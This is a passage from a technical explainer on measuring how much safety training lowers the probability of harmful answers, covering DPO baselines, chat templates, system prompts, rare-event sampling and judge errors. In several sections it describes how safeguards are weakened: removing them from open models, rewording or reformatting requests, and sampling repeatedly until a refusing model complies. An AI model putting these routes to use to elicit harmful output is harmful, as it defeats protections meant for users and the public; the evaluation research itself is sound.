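- Learning the chosen response also raises the probability of similar texts. In the same way, a network that learns to recognize a handwritten 4 becomes slightly more inclined to see a 9.
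- Probabilities must add up to one, so the chosen response's gain comes at the expense of other texts.

As the model becomes confident in the chosen response, training on it does less to raise the likelihood of similar texts, and their likelihood starts to fall. This happens later for texts that are more similar to the training responses, so good responses to test prompts usually began to decline after random English sentences did. Hong and colleagues may not have seen a decline because their run ended too early, though differences in the data or the model could also explain it.

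Ren sees this as one reason SFT alone is not enough for alignment. Early in training, SFT raises the likelihood of many responses that resemble the demonstrations, whether or not they have the qualities the developer wanted. These could easily include harmful answers written in the voice of a helpful assistant. Ren's experiments used models of up to about 3 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in much larger models is uncertain.

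Part of the fall under DPO can therefore undo an earlier rise. In the example with log-probabilities of −180 (base), −160 (SFT) and −175 (DPO) nats, the whole 15-nat fall reverses part of the 20 nats that SFT added. DPO may still have improved safety. The base model may have given the text a low probability mainly because it gave any assistant's answer a low probability, in which case the comparison with the base model is weak evidence about safety.

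The size of the fall also depends on when SFT stops. Suppose the log-probability of the same text is −160 nats after one pass through the SFT data and −168 after six, and DPO lowers it to −175 in both cases. The fall measured during DPO is then 15 nats in the first run and 7 in the second, although the final models give the text the same probability. Real runs would probably not end at the same point, because the squeezing effect is stronger in models whose predictions are already concentrated on a few tokens.

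Some developers might deliberately make the rejected responses more likely before DPO, because running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses can limit the squeezing effect. Ren compared the answers of models trained this way with those of models that had ordinary SFT. ChatGPT preferred the new method's answers in 47% of comparisons before DPO and in 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the figure rose from 47% to 60%. These judgments were of general quality, not safety. The likelihood of the rejected responses would probably fall more during DPO with the new method, but part of that fall would only reverse the increase from SFT.

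### Why training logs use DPO's own reference

Training logs include log-ratios to DPO's reference model because the loss is computed from them. The reference is typically the model produced by SFT, and in the usual setup it is a frozen copy of the model that DPO starts from. That makes it the right baseline for measuring how one DPO run changed the likelihood of the scored texts.

The model a training run starts from is the wrong baseline for the total effect of safety training if an earlier stage had already made harmful responses less likely. Im and colleagues ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a released model that had already been through preference training at Meta. The log-ratios from their run measure the effect of additional training on a finished chat model, but not how much earlier training had lowered the likelihood of a harmful text.

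Repeated rounds of training cause a similar problem. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes several rounds of preference training for a large Nvidia model, some with DPO and some with a related method. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the logged rewards start again from zero every time. Three rounds that each lower a text's log-probability by 5 nats lower it by 15 nats in total, but the last round's log shows only 5. To get the total, a researcher can add the text's log-ratios from every round or compare its log-probability under the first and last models.

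Other methods, such as SimPO, have no reference model, so a logged SimPO reward of −2 measures the text's current likelihood, not how much it has changed. ORPO, which Hong and colleagues propose, combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. If a developer applies it directly to a base model, there is no SFT checkpoint, and the comparison has to start from the base model or from a point partway through the run.

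### The safety gap

For open models, the baseline can also be a version made after release by removing the model's safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how much this removal increases a model's "effective dangerous capabilities", meaning its ability to answer harmful requests with accurate, usable instructions. They call the increase the *safety gap*. The ideal test would ask both models realistic dangerous questions and have experts check the answers. The researchers know of no such benchmark and point out that publishing one could be dangerous.

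They therefore multiply two separate measurements, accuracy a and compliance c:

$$\text{gap} = a_u c_u - a_r c_r$$

The subscript u marks the model without safeguards, and r marks the released model. Accuracy is the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and cyberattacks. These questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit counts the most probable answer letter as the model's choice, even if a refusal would have been more likely. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model goes along with, as judged by another language model.

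The gap is a difference that also depends on the model's knowledge, so it can vary even when safeguards reduce compliance by the same factor. Suppose two models both comply with 95% of dangerous requests without safeguards and 5% with them. The smaller model answers 50% of the knowledge questions correctly and the larger one 80%, with or without safeguards. The safeguards lower compliance by a factor of 19 in both models, but the gap is 0.45 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger. A model with the same compliance rates that guesses among the four options would have a gap of 0.225.

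In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap widens with model size. The safeguards therefore hold back more in larger models, but they don't necessarily work better or worse. Larger models' knowledge was only part of the reason, since removing the safeguards also raised compliance with the chemistry questions more in those models.

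Removing a model's safeguards does not restore the model as it was before safety training. Removal may leave some refusals in place, or make the model more compliant than it was at any earlier checkpoint. It can also damage other abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues tried two removal methods and found that one better preserved the quality of answers to harmless questions, so even a single released model can have more than one such baseline.

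New safety training can also start from such models. Kumar and colleagues did this with DPO, which lowered the average rate of harmful answers to 23.5%. The drop fairly measures the effect of DPO on those models. But the original releases may well have given fewer harmful answers than the retrained models did before DPO, so 23.5% could be an increase over the original releases.

### Closed models

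The developer of a closed model can compare it with any checkpoint it has kept. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, scored their dangerous target sentences on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. Those scores would have allowed them to compare each released model with its base model, but the paper is about forecasting and averages its forecasting errors over all four models, so it doesn't show how much less likely the sentences were in the released versions.

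Outsiders usually have access only to the finished model. Even for open models, developers typically test only the safety-trained version for harmful behavior before release, according to Dombrowski and colleagues. The finished model's probability of a harmful response still gives an upper limit on the reduction factor, because the probability before training can't have been more than 100%. If a model gives harmful answers 0.4% of the time, safety training can have made them at most 250 times less likely, and it may have had no effect.

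Another vendor's model can't stand in for the missing checkpoint, because the two models differ in size, pretraining data and all later training. Suppose one vendor's safety training lowers the probability of a harmful response from 40% to 0.4%, and another's lowers it from 2% to 0.2%. The second model is half as likely to respond harmfully to these requests, but its training reduced the probability only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for the first. Someone who sees only the final probabilities might conclude that the second vendor has the better training method.

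The rates may also reflect filters that a vendor can place around a closed model to block dangerous requests or answers. A user who sees a refusal often can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it. Comparing a model with a newer one from the same vendor raises most of the same problems, because the two may have different base models and filters.

Comparing the two vendors' models is still useful to someone choosing between them. If both models receive the same requests and the same judge rates the answers, the comparison shows which gives fewer harmful answers to those requests. The likelihoods of fixed harmful texts are less useful, even if both vendors provide log-probabilities. A text that resembles one model's usual style will tend to have a higher likelihood under that model, whether or not the model is more likely to give a harmful answer.

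## Prompt templates and the wording of requests

Before a chat model receives a user's request, software wraps it in a *chat template*, the fixed text and special tokens that mark who wrote each message and where it ends. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the Llama 3 format, in which one token opens the text, a header before each message names its role (system, user or assistant), and another token closes the message. The prompt ends with an assistant header, so the natural continuation is an answer. The model needs this cue because chat models, like base models, continue a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains.

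The x in π(y|x) is the whole formatted prompt, including the template, and not just the user's words. A model can therefore have a different harm probability for the same request in two templates. Small template errors can also greatly change the likelihood of a text. If a researcher leaves out the closing assistant header, a chat model will almost certainly produce the header before anything else, so a harmful text placed directly after the user's message gets a tiny probability. A base model doesn't have this tendency. Comparing the two models would therefore make the text seem to have become far less likely during training, even if the training had nothing to do with safety.

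### One model in several formats

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters. They gave three small chat models the same 1,600 harmful prompts with different parts of the chat template removed. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful.

| Format | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
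|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| Without the tokens that mark the start of the text and the ends of turns | 16.4% | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| Without role markers | 22.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Plain text with "Instruction" and "Response" headings | 35.4% | 17.8% | 33.9% |
| The request alone | 35.7% | 14.5% | 32.1% |

Llama's rate of harmful responses nearly triples when the same request is in plain text, without the template. No single part of the template explains the differences, since removing the role markers reduces Qwen's safety most, while Gemma is almost as safe with the bare request as with the full template.

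In an earlier study, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They gave the model 400 direct harmful requests and counted the answers that GPT-4 gave the top harmfulness rating. The rate was 2.75% in a minimal chat format, and 11.75% and 16.25% in two text formats without chat markers. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 requests, the rate was at most 0.19% (one request) in every format, so an easy test can completely hide the effect of the format.

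The prompt format can also determine whether training appears to reduce safety. Budathoki and colleagues trained the Llama model to match a larger model's token probabilities on harmless instructions in plain text. This wasn't safety training, but the measurement problem is the same. In the chat template, the share of harmful answers rose from 12.2% to 29.8%. In plain text it fell from 35.4% to 33.3%, a change small enough to be noise. With only the boundary tokens removed from the chat template, it rose by just 1.1 percentage points.

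One reason is that training tends to have its largest effect in the format it was done in. When Lyu, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics in one chat format, the rate of harmful answers in that format rose from 4.75% to 46.4%. In the minimal chat format, it rose only from 2.75% to 8.1%. Safety training normally uses a chat template, so its benefit may also be largest there. Most of these models have lower rates in their chat formats, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

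### When "before" is a base model

An SFT checkpoint and the safety-trained model made from it usually share a template, so researchers can test both in the same familiar format. A base model may never have seen the template. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two language models whose chat tokens received random vectors before pretraining and kept them unchanged until a later stage, so a checkpoint from before that stage has not learned what the tokens mean. This varies between models. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of under-trained tokens, found that many models contain untrained special tokens, but also that some tokens expected to be untrained had appeared in the training data, probably through code and guides about language models.

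Base models also differ in how well they handle chat templates. The blog post *Base LLMs refuse too* found that the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B had no trouble with its chat template, while that of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense. Gemma gave usable answers after the answering role was renamed from "model" to "assistant" and colons were added, so unfamiliar special tokens may not have been the main problem.

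With plain text, a base model is less likely to seem safe only because it writes nonsense, but the safety-trained model is then outside its usual format. Suppose the base model gives harmful answers 60% of the time in plain text and 4% in the chat template, and the safety-trained model does so 6% and 0.5% of the time. There are then three possible comparisons:

| Format | Fall in harm probability | Reduction factor | What distorts the comparison |
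|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own | 60% to 0.5% | 120 | The format changes along with the model |
| Chat template for both | 4% to 0.5% | 8 | The base model may fail to answer at all |
| Plain text for both | 60% to 6% | 10 | The safety-trained model is outside its usual format |

The factor of 120 is the product of two reductions. Training lowers the probability of a harmful response tenfold in plain text, and moving the trained model from plain text to its chat template lowers it another twelvefold. Part of that twelvefold drop may well come from safety training that works mainly in the chat template. Another part may come from the template's wording, which could have had a similar effect on any model that understood it. The factor of 120 doesn't separate these two causes, but it does measure the difference between the models when people use each in its normal way.

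Researchers commonly give each model its own template. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used official templates for trained models and hand-made ones for base models, chosen "for the best output quality". *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B in plain text with "User" and "Assistant" labels, and the trained versions in their chat templates. Menezes and colleagues also used each model's own template, where it had one, when comparing their Portuguese model with four others.

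A third policy is to report results in both formats for both models. This doubles the number of tests, but it shows whether the reduction depends on the format. In the example, when both models use the same format, the reduction is 8-fold in one format and 10-fold in the other, so most of the 120-fold figure comes from the change of format.

Even with plain-text prompts, a base model's harm probability depends heavily on the text the researcher puts around the request. On 100 harmful requests, the three base models in *Base LLMs refuse too* refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In the discussion below the post, one participant reports that Pythia-12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only "User" and "Assistant" labels. After the participant added an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, the same model refused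 all of them, often by claiming not to understand.

### Manacá's template test

Menezes and colleagues tested how their model, Manacá-1B, responds to unfamiliar templates. They trained it on a Portuguese version of the Alpaca format, which consists of a fixed introduction and text headings for the instruction and the response. They asked it four questions in three variants of this format and in three chat formats whose markers its tokenizer doesn't recognize. The model gave the tokens it generated an average probability of 0.656 in the trained format and 0.347 in the unfamiliar ones.

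The answers also went off topic. In one chat format, a question about photosynthesis led to a description of a photograph, and a question about Brazilian states led to a list of computer parts. If the requests had been harmful, a judge would probably have marked such answers as safe. Leaving the usual format can therefore lower the measured probability of harm if the model no longer understands the request. It can also raise that probability if the model still understands the request but refuses less often, as the Llama results suggest.

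The test is weak evidence of the size of either effect. It used only four factual questions and a checkpoint from before safety training, with no repeated runs. It also measured the model's general confidence rather than harm. The model wrote different text in each format, so the two averages can't be converted into a log-ratio for any particular answer. High confidence also didn't make the answers correct. In a related test, five phrasings within the trained format produced five different wrong answers.

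The model's tokenizer has no chat template configured, so a researcher who uses the standard function for applying one would get the wrong format unless they set the template by hand.

### System prompts

A template can also contain a *system prompt*, an instruction that comes before the user's message. Sometimes the software adds one by default. In the Qwen-2.5 template that Budathoki and colleagues reproduce, the system prompt gives the model's name and describes it as a helpful assistant. According to Qwen's documentation, models from Qwen3 onward have no default system prompt. Comparing Qwen-2.5 and Qwen3 with default settings therefore changes the prompt as well as the model.

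A safety instruction can prevent most of the harmful responses that a test would otherwise detect. When Lyu, Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 400 requests, 11 of its answers received the top harmfulness rating without Meta's recommended safety prompt, and none did with it. Meta had used this prompt in all the evaluations in its technical report on the model, so those results describe the model and the prompt together. The prompt also lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 20.3% to 6.5%.

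The largest of these comparisons, Gupta and Tanwisuth's *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), tested 13 models with 72 system prompts and with none, keeping the requests fixed. Models refused in 20.8% of all responses when the prompt put refusal first, compared with 15.5% for the other prompts. These percentages are low because many of the requests were harmless or tested something else.

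The researchers wanted to know whether the prompts helped models tell unsafe requests from safe ones or just made them refuse more. They used two measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses (not the harm probability), F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means it refuses more readily. The average c was 0.553 for prompts that put answering first and 0.302 for those that put refusal first, and c shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent.

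At the average d′ of about 2.37, this shift in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 81% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%. Unsafe requests that the model doesn't refuse would fall from 26% to 19%, a reduction factor of 1.4 without any training. This factor is small, and a response that isn't a refusal may not be harmful, but the change would be enough to distort a comparison between two similar checkpoints if only one had the prompt. The evidence for the three frontier models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, is limited because each received only 28 to 30 of the requests used for this analysis.

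### Rewording the request

Even with a fixed template and system prompt, the wording of a request can change the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases were not meant as attacks. They then estimated the harm probability for each wording by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the tested model and reweighting the samples. The table gives three of their examples, the first for one request and the other two for another.

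| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewrites | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 300 million-fold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 | 2 million-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 2,000-fold |

These are the worst of 25 rewrites, so they don't show what a typical rewording does. The smallest estimates are also rough. For one original request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, which can't be the true probability. The rewrites also don't always keep the meaning. One published example changes a planned beating into a confrontation, which might reasonably lead a model to respond differently.

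However, direct sampling confirms the effect. For 100 of the requests, the researchers drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%.

Rewording doesn't make harmful answers more common on average. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested seven models on harmful requests translated into 60 languages. For six of the seven, the paraphrases led to a lower overall rate of harmful answers than the main wording did. The large increases in the table come from picking the worst wording, and picking the best could give equally large decreases.

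Angell and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results don't directly show how much a reduction factor varies with wording. But a model that readily complies before safety training may be about equally likely to give a harmful answer whatever the wording. If Phi-4 had given harmful answers half the time to both wordings before safety training, the reduction factor would be 100 billion for the original and about 330 for the rewrite.

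Researchers who measure a reduction on one wording should also report how much it varies across other wordings. They could write 25 versions of each request before seeing any results, give them all to the model before and after safety training in the same template, and calculate a reduction factor for each version. The median and range of these factors would be more informative than any single factor. Both models must receive the same versions, because comparing the original wording before training with the worst rewrite afterwards would make the training look less effective than it was.

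## Sampling rare harmful answers and averaging over prompts

A researcher can estimate a harm probability directly by sampling n answers to a prompt and dividing the number of harmful ones by n. The typical relative error of this estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of harmful answers. A 10% error therefore takes about 100 harmful answers, so estimating a harm probability of 10⁻⁴ with that error requires about a million samples. Ten harmful answers among 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval of 0.05% to 0.18%.

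If none of the n answers is harmful, the estimate is zero, but the true probability may not be. A model with harm probability p gives n harmless answers in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, use the general form of this bound, which also covers samples with some harmful answers. For S harmful answers among n, it is the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S. Direct sampling gives almost no information about how far below the 3/n bound the true probability lies. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that direct sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the estimate is almost always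 zero either way.

A reduction factor computed from zero harmful answers is undefined, but the upper bound on the harm probability gives a lower bound on the factor. Suppose the harm probability was 40% before training and a researcher finds no harmful answers afterwards. The factor is then at least 14 if the researcher sampled 100 answers, 134 for 1,000 and about 1,300 for 10,000. The model is the same in all three cases, so the differences mostly reflect the sample size.

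### Decoding settings

How likely a model is to give a harmful response also depends on how software picks each token. Sampling at *temperature* T divides the token scores by T before the softmax. Values below 1 make likely tokens more likely, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. *Top-p sampling* samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

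Suppose a model starts its answer with either "Sure", which always leads to a harmful answer, or "I", which always leads to a refusal. Safety training lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.6 to 0.001.

| Decoding | Harm probability before | Harm probability after | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 0.1% | 600 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 64% | 0.005% | about 12,000 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 60% | 0 | undefined |
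| Greedy | 100% | 0 | undefined |

All four rows are correct, because each describes a different distribution over answers. The most relevant row is usually the one that matches how people will use the model. Teacher forcing normally gives probabilities at temperature 1 without truncation, so the likelihoods of harmful answers add up to the harm probability in the first row only.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 on the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench. At the higher temperature, fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B complied more often on average, while those of Mistral-7B showed no clear difference. The researchers also discarded every token less than a tenth as likely as the top one, so a model that gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 would never have started an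 answer with it.

Results can also vary between training runs. In their study, two Llama models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds complied with 73% and 82% of the requests. Comparing a model before and after a single training run may therefore give a misleading picture of the training method, even if the researcher samples enough answers from each version.

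### Repeated sampling

Angell and colleagues ran the repeated-sampling test, described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, on five safety-trained models. The table shows the share of the 313 requests that got at least one harmful answer at sampling temperature 1.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
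| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column shows that most of these models can give harmful answers to many requests that they seem to refuse reliably. It doesn't measure the probability of harm, because a request with a harm probability of only 10⁻⁴ has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more.

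Scholten and colleagues found a similar gap when they sampled 1,024 answers per request from three open models. On average, the sampled answers were more toxic than the greedy ones. They also tested a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers revealed nothing, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%. (This doesn't mean that the model leaked that often, since the bound is always higher than the observed rate.)

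Training a model to forget facts, known as *unlearning*, raises much the same measurement problem as safety training. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If the score is simply yes or no, this is the probability of at least one leak, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, averaged over questions. Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate, so they draw n = 200 answers and calculate the share of all possible sets of k that contain a leak. If c of the n answers leak, that share is

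$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

In one experiment, the facts were about invented authors. The original model, which had learned these facts, leaked them in 28.8% of single answers and 88.6% of sets of 128 answers. After a common unlearning method called NPO, the figures were 20.6% and 74.5%. A control model that had never seen the facts scored 16.9% and 62.2%, presumably because many of the answers are easy to guess. Most of the apparent leakage after unlearning is therefore not evidence that the model still remembers the facts. A safety test can use the same kind of control, for example by counting how many texts the judge labels harmful in a set known to be harmless.

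Questions also differ greatly in how likely they are to produce a leak. If every question had a 20.6% chance of a leak per answer, practically every set of 128 answers would contain one. Only 74.5% of sets did, so some questions must have a far lower chance than the average.

Top-p mattered more than temperature in these tests. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, leakage hardly rose with the number of sampled answers, because such a strict cutoff often leaves only one token to choose from. At temperature 0.2 without a top-p cutoff, leakage rose clearly.

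### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate probabilities below the floor of direct sampling. The researcher samples answers from a second model, the *proposal*, which gives harmful answers more often, and corrects for the difference:

1. Sample n answers from the proposal q.
2. Have a judge label each answer as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0).
3. Compute each harmful answer's likelihood under both the tested model π and the proposal, using teacher forcing.
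4. Add up the ratios of these likelihoods, called *weights*, for the harmful answers and divide by n.

$$\hat{H}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i; x)$$

This turns the likelihoods of individual texts, each far too small to mean much alone, into an estimate of the total harm probability. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true value. The proposal generates a text y with probability q(y|x), and the text then contributes its weight, so its expected contribution is

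$$q(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, h(y;x) = \pi(y \mid x)\, h(y;x)$$

Summing over all texts gives the harm probability. For this to work, the proposal must be able to generate every harmful text that the tested model can. Top-p sampling from the proposal can break this condition by discarding some of those texts.

Suppose the tested model gives harmful answer A with probability 0.00008 and harmful answer B with probability 0.00002, so its harm probability is 10⁻⁴. A proposal gives A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time. Dividing the model's probability by the proposal's gives both answers a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the proposal are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 10⁻⁴. Sampling 500 answers directly from the model would most likely have found no harmful answers.

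A different proposal could produce A almost half the time but B only once in 10,000 samples, which would give B a weight of 0.2. In 95% of runs with 500 samples, B would not appear and the estimate would be about 0.00008, which is slightly too low. If B appeared once, the estimate would be about 0.00048, nearly five times the true value. The method is still unbiased, but most runs give an underestimate and a few give a large overestimate.

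The number of samples needed depends on how closely the proposal distribution q matches S, the distribution of the tested model's own harmful answers. A typical text from S is less likely under q than under S by a factor of about e^KL(S‖q), so it takes roughly that many samples from q to produce texts of this kind. A divergence of 5 nats requires about 150 samples, 10 nats about 22,000, and 15 nats about 3.3 million.

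If the proposal is the tested model itself, the divergence is −log H and the formula gives 1/H samples, which is correct for direct sampling. For a harm probability of 10⁻⁴, the divergence is 9.2 nats, and another proposal helps only if its divergence is smaller. This condition is hard to meet for long answers. Even the small shift in wording from the earlier example added up to 15 nats over 300 tokens, which would make a proposal worse than direct sampling. The checkpoint before safety training is an obvious candidate for a proposal, but it fails if training has changed the wording of harmful answers this much.

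Angell and colleagues use a less safe variant of the tested model as their proposal distribution. Their estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy, and they could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. In tests on sycophancy and hallucination, the method was never less accurate than direct sampling, and its advantage was larger when the behavior was rarer.

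These checks cover only part of the range where the method would be most useful. The comparison on harmful requests left out any request that had produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below 10⁻⁴. Estimates such as 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one of the requests given to Phi-4 in the rewording experiment have not been checked directly. If they are wrong, they are more likely to be too low than too high, which would make the reduction from safety training look too large.

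### Weighted ensemble sampling

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a newer method that needs no proposal. They generate all text with the tested model, but spend more of the computation on partial answers that look likely to end in harm. They adapted the method from molecular simulations.

Suppose the model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, 98 look like refusals and two look as if the model might comply. The algorithm gives each of these two groups 50 places and fills them by drawing at random from the group's partial answers, so it drops some refusals and copies the other two answers many times. The refusals had a total weight of 0.98, so each of their 50 places gets 0.98/50 = 0.0196. Each place in the second group gets 0.02/50 = 0.0004. The model then continues all 100 answers,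 and the algorithm normally regroups them at later checkpoints. If it doesn't regroup them again and only ten answers, all from the second group, turn out harmful, the estimated harm probability is 10 × 0.0004 = 0.4%.

This estimate is unbiased however the algorithm forms the groups, though poor grouping makes it noisier. A partial answer with weight w, in a group with total weight W and m places, gets mw/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/m, so their expected total weight is still w.

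Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run. They grouped answers by the model's internal states at first and by the judge's score later. The table gives the error of the average over five runs, relative to a direct estimate from 10,000 samples. The last column, which we added, gives the standard error that the usual formula predicts for direct sampling with the same total number of answers.

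| Type of request | Direct estimate of harm | Weighted ensemble | Method of Angell and colleagues | Direct sampling (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 15.8% | 43.8% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 25.6% | 128.8% | 28% |

Weighted ensemble sampling was more accurate than importance sampling in all three categories, but these harmful answers aren't very rare, so direct sampling would probably have done about as well or better. The comparison may also be unfair to importance sampling. For disinformation, only 2.34% of the proposal's answers were harmful, slightly fewer than for the tested model, so the proposal was no less safe in that category. A better proposal might have given much more accurate estimates.

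In a test with rarer events, the researchers estimated how often a very small model's children's stories turned toxic. For one opening, the reference estimate was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers calculated that the best versions of the method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by the judge's score alone did worse than direct sampling, and random grouping did worse still. The average estimates of the best versions were within 1% to 4% of the reference, but this agreement is partly luck, because the reference came from about a million stories, only about 13 of them toxic, and the spread between runs was larger than the probability itself.

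The weighted ensemble method has a clearer advantage over importance sampling when the definition of harm changes after sampling. For another opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, which raised the reference probability from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. When they reused their existing samples, the importance sampling estimate was off by 58%, while versions of the weighted ensemble method were off by 1% to 14%. An importance sampling proposal built to produce one kind of harm may rarely produce the kinds that a wider definition adds. A developer who expects to change the judge between two rounds of safety training therefore has a reason to prefer the weighted ensemble.

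### Scoring the estimates

To compare such methods, researchers need a way to score their errors. Squared error hardly penalizes an estimate of 10⁻⁵ when the truth is 10⁻⁹, because both numbers are so small. Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate p̂:

$$L = \frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, and such estimates are common for rare events. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, but this adjustment requires knowing the true probabilities.

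Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a more general loss:

$$L = \int_{p}^{\hat{p}} (t - p)\,(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\, dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. Setting ε = 0 and α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high have the same loss.

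The best method depended on α. The methods estimated how often a random input would lead small language models of one to four layers to predict a particular token, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The paper's own method did best or tied for best at α = 1.5. At α = 2, an older method did better because it tended to overestimate and so avoided the heavier penalty on underestimates. Estimating the probability of harmful answers to a fixed prompt is a different problem, so this ranking may not carry over, but the choice of penalty still matters. Underestimating the harm probability after training by a factor of ten makes the reduction look ten times larger, while the same error before training makes it look ten times smaller. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overstating the benefit of safety training should therefore penalize underestimates more for the model after training and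 overestimates more for the model before training.

### Judge errors

Better sampling doesn't help if the judge makes more mistakes than the model gives harmful answers. If the judge recognizes a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured harm probability is

$$H_{\text{measured}} = sH + f(1 - H)$$

As the harm probability H approaches zero, the measured value approaches f. Suppose s is 90%, f is 1%, and safety training lowers H from 50% to 0.01%. The measured value falls from 45.5% to about 1.0%, a factor of 45, although H falls by a factor of 5,000. Further safety training would barely change the measured value.

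The earlier example from Menezes and colleagues shows the effect on real data. Their safety training raised refusals from about 1–3% to 97.2% of 218 harmful requests. If all six flagged answers are counted as harmful, the rate of harmful answers fell from about 98% to 2.8%, a factor of 36. If only the one confirmed failure is counted, it fell to 0.46%, a factor of about 210.

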